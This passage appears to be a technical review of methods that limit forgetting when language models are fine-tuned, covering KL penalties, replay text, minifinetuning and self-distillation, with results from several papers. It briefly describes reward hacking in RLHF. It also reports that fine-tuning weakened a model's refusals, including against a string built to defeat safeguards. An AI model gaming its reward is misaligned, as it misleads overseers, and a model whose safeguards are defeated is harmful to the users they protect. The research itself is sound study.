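| 10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

At λ = 0.1 the penalty hardly affects what the model learns from the example, and at λ = 10 the model learns almost nothing from it. "Sunny" stays twice as likely as "cloudy" at every positive λ, whereas plain SFT does nothing to preserve information of this kind. For any λ below 1, the reference token becomes the most probable, however low its original probability. A model that always outputs its top token can therefore learn the new answer while its probabilities stay closer to the original than under plain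 SFT.

The penalty has no effect at the start of training. Cross-entropy pushes the model's raw scores in the direction q − p, while the penalty pushes them in the direction λ(p₀ − p), which is zero before the first update. The penalty's push grows as the model moves away from the original, until the two pushes cancel at the optimum.

This calculation covers just the task's own text, where the penalty can only limit the change that training on the reference answer would make. It protects the model's coding or arithmetic only if limiting that change also reduces the damage to the weights those skills share with the task.

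Many papers use the reverse direction, KL(tuned‖original), for which the same λ has a different effect. Writing p now for the probability of the reference token alone, and p₀ for its original value, the optimum satisfies

log[p / (1 − p)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + 1/(λp).

For "cold" this gives 0.48 at λ = 1, somewhat less than under forward KL, but 0.9996 at λ = 0.1. If the model became certain of "cold", the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would be only −log 0.1, or 2.3 nats. With enough training, a small reverse penalty therefore lets a model memorise the reference answer almost completely.

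The reverse form comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned score of what people prefer. A model can learn to give answers that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. A KL penalty limits this by limiting how far the model can move from the original. The penalty was used there mainly to keep the score meaningful, and on-policy RL usually causes little forgetting even without it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT should routinely use the same penalty.

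### Penalties on the task's answers

Riemer and colleagues' results support their argument. They trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five short writing tasks, such as simplifying a passage or composing a headline, using 1,000 examples per task. Although they used LoRA and added weights amounting to less than 0.5% of each model, the average score on six general tests fell by 15.4 points without a penalty. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before training.

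Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, report the opposite result. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on worked solutions to questions about company finances (FinQA). Both groups used reverse KL with the same range of weights, yet the outcomes have little in common:

| λ | Short writing tasks: forgetting | Short writing tasks: gain | FinQA: forgetting | FinQA: accuracy |
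|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 73.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 54.8 | 73.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 71.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 67.4 | 66.0 |

(The gain is in points of BERTScore, which rates how similar an answer is to the reference. The models started at about 81.)

On the writing tasks, a weight of 0.001 nearly halved forgetting without reducing what the models learned, and 0.01 removed most of the remaining forgetting but modestly reduced learning. On FinQA, no weight helped. At 0.1, the model did worse on the task than the original, which scored 70.5 in the paper's main experiments, and its HumanEval score fell to zero.

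Chavan and colleagues also trained on science questions, where the penalised models averaged 60 to 64 on general tests, compared with 78 for the original model. That sweep had no run without the penalty (λ = 0), so we can't tell from it whether the penalty helped. An unpenalised run elsewhere in the paper scored 36.6 on HumanEval, while the penalised runs scored between 50.6 and 77.4, which suggests the penalty may have helped. But the two sets of runs may not be comparable, since the original model scored 59.7 on MMLU-Pro in one and 73.0 in the other.

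The direction of the KL cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups used the same one. They also used the same nominal weights, but the penalty may not have been equally strong in practice. At λ = 0.1, Riemer and colleagues' models learned very little, whereas the science model still gained about 15 points on its task. The difference may come from how the code adds up the penalty. If it averages the task loss over the tokens of an answer but sums the KL, a weight of 0.1 on a fifty-token answer acts like a weight of 5.

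A study with a larger model also suggests that λ = 0.1 can be mild. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions and answers from circuit textbooks. With a reverse KL penalty at λ = 0.1, the model scored 84.6% on a test of 1,181 circuit questions, up from 68.9% before training and 2.7 points above SFT alone. The researchers attribute the improvement to reduced forgetting, but they tested only circuit knowledge and design. They also mixed general examples into the training data and used a very low learning rate.

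The training differed in other ways that probably matter. The writing tasks had short answers and LoRA restricted the update, whereas the FinQA model learned from long reasoning traces and training could change all its weights. The tests also differed. Four of the six that Riemer and colleagues used are multiple-choice, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, while several of Chavan and colleagues' tests require the model to write out a solution or a working program. A change of format alone can ruin the score on these written tests.

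The one-token calculation suggests that the FinQA runs also failed because reverse KL at a weight of 0.1 or less left the model free to memorise almost completely. In the experiments described below, the forward KL penalties that worked on task text had weights between about 0.3 and 3. Repeating the FinQA runs with forward KL at a weight near 1 would be a useful test.

Poor tuning of the learning rate may have made the baseline look worse than it should. In a separate sweep on FinQA, plain SFT reached its highest task accuracy at the lowest rate tried, 0.00001, a fifth of the rate in the paper's main experiments. The damage was still avoidable at the higher rate, though, since Chavan and colleagues' own method, which blocks changes along the dominant directions of each weight matrix, reached 73.0% on FinQA and slightly raised the average score on general tests.

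### Penalties on other text

Trainers can avoid the conflict between the two terms by applying the task loss to the new examples and the penalty to replay text, which resembles the model's earlier training data. A model with enough capacity can then match the reference answers on the new examples and its original predictions on the replay text, so λ no longer determines a compromise between them at each token.

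In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) could therefore set λ to 10, a weight that would have left "cold" at 0.18 on task text. They trained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Of the methods they compared, forward KL on the original pages led to the least forgetting, and next-token training on the same pages came close. LoRA without replay led to less learning and more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

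Developers rarely publish a model's training data, but samples from the original model approximate it. If x is a whole text sampled from the original model and p(x) is its probability under the tuned model, the average of −log p(x) equals KL(original‖tuned) plus a constant. Ordinary next-token training on these samples therefore has the same expected gradient as a KL penalty. The penalty gives a less noisy signal because it covers the whole vocabulary at each position.

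Marek and colleagues first tested self-generated replay on a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Adding these examples to the training mix eliminated forgetting, whereas accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without them.

Chat models are harder to sample from because their later training teaches them to answer prompts rather than write them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. The first three samples began with the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and a piece of Python code, respectively. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on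 tests of science and general knowledge.

A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to the model's own samples or to public text used to pretrain a different model, OLMo 3. But next-token training on the same OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forced the model to learn another unfamiliar distribution, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

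Riemer and colleagues had more success with next-token training on substitute text. Adding one passage from an open collection of web pages for each task example cut average forgetting from 15.4 to 5.4 points. Using three passages per example and a KL weight of 0.001 cut it to 2.0, and the models learned the tasks as well as before. The paper defines the KL term for task examples but does not specify whether it also covered the web text, so it is unclear which text the penalty must cover. The two papers' results on next-token replay may differ because Riemer and colleagues' models forgot so much without it that even imperfectly matched text helped.

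They also tried replay text that the models generated themselves, but found it too uniform to make much difference. Generating text from a bare document marker may give more variety than asking a chat model for examples, though neither paper compares the two.

Even ideal replay text cannot prevent all forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With a KL penalty on self-generated text, the lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained model could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, and λ only determined how much of each it kept. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit could matter in practice, but most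 of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

Larger models forgot less when Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, but they forgot more in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, both in points and as a share of their starting score. Riemer and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size and, unlike Marek and colleagues, did not stop training at a fixed level of performance on the new task. Spare capacity makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but nothing in the ordinary SFT objective favours using it that way.

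Replay also weakens the case for a low learning rate. In the English and Spanish experiments, lower rates reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps to reach the same loss on Spanish. With replay text in each batch, the model could train at a high rate and reach that loss much sooner without the usual forgetting.

### Gentler pulls on the task text

Some methods keep the convenience of task text but reduce the conflict with the lesson. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, set the strength of the pull separately for each token. Their target is

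(1 − α) · p₀ + α · q,

which is the optimum derived above, with α in place of 1/(1 + λ). If the original model's top choice differs from the reference token, α is just large enough to put the reference token ahead by a margin τ, usually 0.25. When the weather model sees "cold", α comes to 0.5, and the target is 0.3 for "sunny", 0.15 for "cloudy" and 0.55 for "cold". If the reference token was already the top choice, its probability rises by τ, so "sunny" would go from 0.6 to 0.85. With this margin, a wrong prediction gets an α between 0.25 and about 0.63, equivalent to a λ between 3 and 0.6.

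The experiments used models with 270 million to 1.1 billion parameters and 4 million tokens of medical, legal or mathematical text. Belcak and colleagues measured learning as the percentage fall in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the new domain, and forgetting as the percentage rise on general web text. For the largest model trained on legal text, plain fine-tuning lowered perplexity on legal text by 16.9% and raised it on web text by 0.9%. Minifinetuning lowered it by 13.6% and raised it by 0.3%. This is about two thirds less forgetting, but plain fine-tuning had caused little forgetting in the first place.

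Variants of the method show which tokens cause the harm. One variant trained the model to match its original predictions where they were correct and the bare reference token where they were wrong. On legal text, this variant learned less than plain fine-tuning at every model size and forgot more. Softening the target where the original predictions were wrong then reduced forgetting by more than half. This fits the finding in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that most forgetting comes from tokens where the reference contradicts a confident prediction.

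Belcak and colleagues also compared their method with replay of real web text, which made up half of each batch. Across three models and three domains, replay led to slightly more learning and no more forgetting than their method in every case. Replay had an advantage because they measured forgetting on the same kind of text, but the comparison still favours replay whenever suitable text is available.

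In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras and colleagues keep one weight for all tokens but blur the two distributions before comparing them. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of T = 2.5, the weather model's original distribution becomes roughly (0.45, 0.34, 0.22), and the holiday-brochure model's goes from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.61, 0.19, 0.19). The forward KL between the two falls from 0.36 nats to 0.07, so the student is freer to move away from the original model.

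Raising T differs from lowering λ because it evens out the distribution, so the penalty gives more of its weight to unlikely tokens, about which a small training set provides little evidence. At T = 1 the method is an ordinary KL penalty, and as T approaches infinity, it becomes plain SFT. For a simplified model with fixed internal features, Daras and colleagues prove that some combination of λ and a value of T other than 1 does at least as well as either extreme, and almost always better.

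They tested the method by teaching Qwen3 base models to follow instructions from about 20,000 examples. A quarter of the updates used the blurred penalty and the rest used SFT, which amounts to a λ of about 0.33. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original | SFT | KL penalty (T = 1) | Ambient SFT (T = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 33.8 | 24.3 | 35.1 | 40.4 |
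| HumanEval+ (code) | 78.4 | 68.0 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 45.6 | 36.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 37.9 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 52.3 |

Most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. Averaged over eight tests, the ordinary KL penalty improved on SFT by 17.0% in relative terms and the blurred one by 20.3%. With either penalty, models learned less of the instruction-following that the training was supposed to teach. With the blurred penalty, the shortfall was about 5 points for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and zero for the 14-billion-parameter model. Choosing a separate temperature for each source of training data recovered nearly all of the shortfall for the smallest model and more than made up for it in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

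Blurring mattered more for reasoning. Daras and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on about 22,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, a skill the original model largely lacked. The ordinary penalty lowered the average result by 7.3% relative to SFT, while the blurred penalty raised it by 3.5%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores were 36.2 with the ordinary penalty, 39.8 with SFT and 44.5 with the blurred penalty. Pushing the model to match the original exactly does the most harm when the new training requires a large change in behaviour.

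*SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the prompt. SFT usually computes its loss only on the answer, but the model also makes a prediction at every position in the prompt. Keeping those predictions close to the original model's doesn't directly oppose learning the reference answer, and it needs no extra text. The method suits retrieval tasks particularly well because their prompts contain long passages of ordinary prose, which can act much like replay text.

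They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on CRAG, a set of questions accompanied by retrieved web pages. Training lowered its IFEval score from 71.9 to 48.8. Adding a reverse KL penalty on the prompt, with a weight of 0.5, raised the IFEval score to 62.1 and the CRAG score from 8.8 to 10.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. Replaying prompts and answers the model had generated itself brought IFEval to 58.0 but lowered the CRAG score to 6.2. Across five model sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the prompt penalty recovered between 32% and 89% of the lost IFEval score and never reduced the CRAG score.

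Huang and colleagues argue that matching the answer tokens would interfere with learning, as the one-token calculation predicts, but their main experiments do not test this. They compared the prompt penalty with matching the model's internal activations, which left IFEval scores between 47 and 51.

### New facts that disturb old ones

A penalty on task text should be most useful when the knowledge at risk resembles the new material. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Teaching a model new facts can make it give wrong answers to similar questions it used to answer correctly, and they count those errors as hallucinations.

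Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 simple questions whose answers it already knew and 8,000 whose answers it didn't. They then tested it on similar facts that it had known before training but that weren't in the training set. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high, so learning new facts caused the drop.

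Kaplan and colleagues used forward KL on the training text, with λ = 1. Their teacher was a copy of the model frozen after one pass through the known facts, rather than the original model. This copy had already learned the format, so the penalty did not discourage the model from using it. Accuracy on the old facts then fell by only about 2 points, and accuracy on the new ones was less than 1.5 points below SFT. The one-token optimum helps to explain why the penalty interfered so little with learning new facts. At λ = 1, even an answer that the teacher considers almost impossible ends up with a probability of about one half, which is usually enough to make it the model's top choice. Kaplan and colleagues also sharpened both distributions with a temperature of 0.5, which changes the exact probability but not the ranking.

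To find out how learning new facts damages knowledge of old ones, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million facts about realistic names, but by at most 4 points after a million facts about random codes. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed realistic parts with code caused intermediate losses. Losses were larger for the types of name that the model represented internally as more similar to real places.

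Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each place to an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two representations are. For the same reason, limiting the change in output for Bergadena also limits the change for Milan, even though Milan never appears in the training text.

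Penalties on the weights protected old facts much less well than the KL penalty did. In the original experiment, accuracy on those facts ended at 91% with the KL penalty, but between 78% and 84% with methods such as penalising distance from the earlier weights. A penalty on the size of a weight change treats changes of the same size alike, whether or not they alter the model's answers.

The method also worked on less artificial data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, without retuning the penalty. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under SFT and 1.7 points with the penalty, and the model's answers did slightly better in a standard instruction-following comparison. Training only the attention layers limited the fall to 0.9 points, but the answers did worse in that comparison.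 In the earlier experiment, the model had learned almost no new facts under the same restriction.

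## Learning from the model's own version of the reference answer

A KL penalty limits how far the model moves to reproduce the reference answer, but leaves the answer itself unchanged. Trainers can instead change the answer by having the model read the reference and then respond in its own manner. The response should teach the same thing in wording the model was already likely to produce, so training on it should change the model's existing behaviour less. The copy that reads the reference serves as an informed teacher, mainly to show the student new behaviour.

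Two methods built on this idea share the name self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model rewrites the training answers once and then trains on the rewritten set with ordinary SFT. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues), the student writes its own answers throughout training and the informed teacher corrects them.

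### Rewriting the training answers

Yang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each training instruction with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. One instruction asked for three types of machine learning algorithm. The reference named them in a single sentence, while the model's version introduced them and then gave a numbered list. For arithmetic problems, a program checked that the rewritten solution reached the right final number. If it didn't, the researchers kept the original solution. They then trained the model with LoRA on the resulting dataset.

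| Training data | Test | Original model | SFT | SFT on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Tool calls | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Tool calls | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| Tool calls | Code (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Arithmetic | Tool calls | 19.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Code | Code (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
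| Code | Tool calls | 19.6 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

When the model was trained on tool calls, rewriting the reference answers preserved nearly all of the arithmetic ability that SFT lost. The difference on HumanEval was only nine problems out of 164. Rewriting recovered little of the lost tool-use skill when the model was trained on code.

Fine-tuning also weakened the model's refusals, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. The original model gave safe responses to 99.8% of harmful requests, and to 88.9% when the researchers appended a string designed to defeat its safeguards. SFT on arithmetic lowered these figures to 82.1% and 54.8%, while training on rewritten answers lowered them to 87.1% and 65.6%. Rewriting helped much more with Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. The figures were 81.7% and 26.5% after SFT on the original answers, and 96.4% and 72.7% after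 training on rewritten ones. The test searched responses for keywords, so it is a rough measure of safety.

General helpfulness recovered most completely. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 66.0% of comparisons. This win rate fell to 23.4% after SFT on arithmetic but was 66.7% after training on rewritten solutions. Much of the drop was probably due to a change in style, because the arithmetic solutions are terse and a model that has learned to be terse everywhere will do badly in such comparisons even if it has lost no knowledge.

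As the researchers replaced more of the original answers with rewritten ones, scores on other abilities rose and the trained model's outputs stayed closer to the original model's. But familiar wording alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT also trained on a fixed set of the model's own answers, and it caused severe forgetting at a high learning rate.

### Mixing informed and uninformed tokens

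*MIXSD* (2026) takes rewriting a step further by letting the model's uninformed habits supply part of the text. Two copies of the frozen original model continue the same growing answer. One has the reference answer in its prompt, and the other sees only the question. At each position, the uninformed copy supplies the next token with probability m, and the informed copy supplies it otherwise. The student then trains on the finished text by ordinary SFT. Averaged over many draws, the target at each position is

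(1 − m) · π(· | question, reference, text so far) + m · π(· | question, text so far).

This mixture has the same form as the optimum for SFT with a forward KL penalty, except that the informed teacher's distribution replaces the bare reference token. An m of 0.3 corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.43. Mixing changes nothing where the copies agree, but where they disagree about the new fact, the uninformed copy sometimes inserts a wrong guess, so a large m should impair learning.

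The experiments taught Qwen3 models facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The table shows how well the models recalled those facts and their average score on five general tests of mathematics, code and knowledge. The on-policy method in the third row resembles the one used by Shenfeld and colleagues, but it samples eight answers per question.

| Method | 1.7B: recall | 1.7B: general | 4B: recall | 4B: general | 8B: recall | 8B: general |
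|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 5.1 | 100 | 60.6 | 99 | 61.8 |
| Informed text only (m = 0) | 96 | 8.6 | 99 | 76.4 | 100 | 66.7 |
| m = 0.3 | 100 | 39.9 | 94 | 74.3 | 99 | 70.0 |
| m = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |
| m = 0.7 | 71 | 36.1 | 85 | 79.9 | 73 | 70.8 |

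In the two larger models, most of the benefit came from informed text alone. In the smallest model, informed text alone did more damage than SFT, and only mixing helped.

In the mixed text at m = 0.3, the original model gave 4% to 8% of the tokens a probability below about 1 in 3,000, compared with 27% to 42% in the reference answers. The mixed text still contained most of the distinct unlikely tokens from the reference answers, so it kept the new information. This supports the finding in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that a minority of conflicting tokens causes most of the harm.

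Much of the damage from SFT again came from the new material intruding into answers rather than from lost knowledge. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the smallest model's wrong answers on MMLU contained fictional names from the training data, and nearly all the rest were short, template-like replies. Only 0.4% were coherent attempts that reached the wrong answer. With mixed text, at least 71% of the errors were such coherent attempts.

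Mixing works less well for calculations with many steps. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned invented operations on digits, its accuracy on them was 89.1% at m = 0.3 but 52.0% at m = 0.5, probably because a single uninformed token can make every later step wrong. Considerable forgetting also remained. The original model could work out 65.4% of a separate set of simple operations from examples in the prompt, compared with 2.4% after SFT and 28.6% after training at m = 0.3.

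### Scoring the reference text without generating anything

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, train the model without generating text. The student receives the question and then the reference answer one token at a time, as in SFT. The teacher receives the same tokens but already has the full answer in its prompt. At each position, the student minimises the forward KL from the teacher's distribution, so the target keeps some probability on alternatives such as "mass" where the reference uses "weight". The teacher's weights move towards the student's at a rate of 0.01.

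On tool use and three sets of science questions, this method raised average accuracy on the new task by 0.6 to 1.8 points over SFT across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It did little for retention. After training on tool use, the average score on five general tests was between 0.04 and 0.8 points higher than after SFT. After training on recent news, the average was higher than after SFT for two of three models and slightly lower for the third.

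Probabilities for individual tokens suggest that this happens because a softer target on someone else's text still teaches the student to write that text. Zhu and colleagues examined positions where the informed teacher was unsure of the reference token, giving it an average probability of 0.55. The original model, without the answer, gave it 0.10. SFT raised this to 0.94, and their method raised it to 0.86. They attribute the overshoot past the teacher's initial 0.55 to the moving teacher, which becomes more confident as it follows the student. The original model's five most likely tokens at these positions held 88% of the probability before training, 5% after SFT and 10% after their method.

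They also compared their method with SFT plus a forward KL penalty. On the news questions, models trained with penalty weights of 0.3 and above learned much less than with SFT alone. Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of this shortfall at a weight of 1, but their teacher had already learned the answer format.

### Correcting the student's own answers

The method of Shenfeld and colleagues moves the comparison onto text that the student writes. Each training step goes as follows:

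1. The student sees only the question and writes one answer.
2. The teacher receives the question, an expert demonstration introduced as an example response, and an instruction to give "a response of your own, including the thinking process".
3. The teacher then reads the student's answer and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. It writes nothing itself.
4. The student's weights change so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's, and the teacher's weights shift 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's.

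Suppose the weather model is the student and the demonstration is a forecast of cold weather. With that forecast in its prompt, the teacher might give "sunny" a probability of 0.15, "cloudy" 0.15 and "cold" 0.70. The last two columns show how strongly each direction of KL pushes the student's raw score for each token.

| Token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
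|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| cloudy | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.69 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.70 | +1.95 | +0.60 | +0.28 |

The student learns about "cold" even if it wrote "sunny", because the loss compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried estimating the loss from the sampled tokens alone, which made training noisier. In this example, forward KL pushes the probability of "cold" up about twice as hard as reverse KL does, and the gap grows as the student's own probability for the token shrinks.

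That difference may explain some confusion about the method. The January 2026 version of the paper gives the loss as reverse KL. The August revision reports better results with forward KL, but it keeps the reverse-KL derivation and its pseudocode still refers to a reverse-KL gradient. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a documentation page for a reimplementation, describes the loss as forward KL. Zhu and colleagues used forward KL when they tested the method, citing a known issue in the released code. The practical method is therefore best understood as forward KL on the student's own text.

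The choice affects the theory. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret their method as RL with a reward that nobody had to write. Consider RL that maximises the average reward r while penalising distance from the current model πₖ:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖πₖ).

The best model is π\*(y|x), proportional to πₖ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π\*(y|x) − log πₖ(y|x)] + a constant,

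where the constant is the same for every answer to a question. Ordinarily π\* is unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the informed teacher approximates it, so the reward for an answer is how much more likely the answer becomes once the model has seen demonstration c:

r = log π(y|x, c) − log πₖ(y|x).

The reward is the sum of the table's log ratios over the tokens of the answer, so "cold" adds 1.95 and "sunny" subtracts 1.39. Following the RL gradient for this reward is equivalent to reducing the reverse KL from the teacher. This equivalence doesn't hold for forward KL, which the best-performing version used, so the argument applies only loosely to that version.

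The assumption is that the teacher does the task nearly perfectly and stays as close to the current model as such performance allows. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β is very small, π\* is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. *RL's Razor* identifies this as the closest distribution that is always right. On tool use, where the teacher solved every problem, the researchers read 50 of its reasoning traces and found valid steps in all of them, so it wasn't merely copying the tool call. The teacher is also closer to the original model than the SFT model is (0.68 nats against 1.26), but a still closer target may exist.

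### What the student learned and kept

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which reweights the reference answers to imitate on-policy data. "Older abilities" is the average score on six general tests, which was 65.5 for the original model.

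| Method | Chemistry | Older abilities | Tool use | Older abilities | Medicine | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned the most in each case and forgot the least. After chemistry training, their scores fell only slightly on average, but their score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell further, from 74.3 to 66.8. With SFT, the same score fell to 35.3.

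The researchers then trained one model on all three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, the model learned each new skill while keeping the earlier ones, whereas with SFT, its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. However, *Denser neq Better* reports that a related on-policy self-distillation method sped up learning on the current task but failed to prevent forgetting across a series of tasks.

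The gains seem to come from more than choosing existing answers more consistently. When the researchers drew up to 128 answers per question and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, the self-distilled model still beat both the original and the SFT model.

To test new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Before training on this material, the model answered none of the questions about it correctly. The teacher received the relevant article and a worked answer, while the student received only the question. Some test questions covered the facts indirectly, for example by asking which countries needed international aid that year.

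| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The teacher needed both the article and the worked answer in its prompt. When it had only the article, the student's score for fully correct answers was 75%, and when it had only the worked answer, the student's score was even lower.

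The method also suits training long-reasoning models on data that contains only short answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions and used 4,612 tokens per answer on average. SFT on answers without reasoning shortened its responses to 3,273 tokens and lowered its accuracy to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened them only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. The informed teacher still reasons before answering, so its predictions don't train the student to stop reasoning.

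Part of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text. The researchers also trained students for tool use on answers written by the same informed teacher, once with ordinary SFT and once by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both methods did better than SFT on the demonstrations, but neither was as accurate as the on-policy method.

### How far the results carry over

The baseline deserves the same scrutiny as in the earlier comparisons of SFT with RL, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates for every method but kept the version that did best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues showed that SFT tuned this way can cause much more forgetting than a slightly gentler version.

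Thinking Machines found a much smaller advantage when it ran the official code on the same model. After training on tool use, the self-distilled models scored between 67.0% and 69.1%, depending on the settings, and the SFT model scored 66.0%. On a 97-question test, that is a difference of one to three questions, compared with about seven in the original paper. The SFT model also did as well as the self-distilled ones on chemistry questions, so it showed no sign of having forgotten more chemistry.

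A second experiment by Thinking Machines, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, showed a clearer benefit. The model started at 46.4% on the science questions. After training on tool use at three learning rates, its science score had fallen by 9 to 17 points with SFT, while with self-distillation it had changed by between −1 and +7. The next stage trained these models on science:

| Learning rate | SFT: tool use | SFT: science | Self-distillation: tool use | Self-distillation: science |
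|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.0005 | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 64.7 | 35.1 | 60.8 |

At the middle learning rate, SFT kept all of its skill with tools and did slightly better than self-distillation on both tasks. But in the first stage, the same rate had caused SFT's largest loss on science. Self-distillation seems to make the choice of learning rate matter less, which is useful because developers can't always measure what a model is losing. It does not remove the risk of such losses, as the results at the highest rate show.

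The approach depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than SFT for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. But size alone does not reliably predict how well self-distillation works. When Zhu and colleagues used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on tool use, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%.

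The two groups disagree most about new knowledge. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on recent news, three models trained by self-distillation scored 6% to 10%, whereas those trained by SFT scored 36% to 48%. Self-distillation retained the most, but largely because it had learned so little. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student with no relevant knowledge writes poor answers, which the teacher can't correct reliably. That can't be the whole explanation, since Shenfeld and colleagues' students also began with no correct answers. But Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher saw the full article, while Zhu and colleagues' saw only the reference answer, which was the weaker form of help in the disaster experiment. Zhu and colleagues also used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every method, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned these settings for each method and found that self-distillation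 benefited from more epochs.

Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that generating answers during training takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the running time. Their method needs only one answer per question, while GRPO needs a group.

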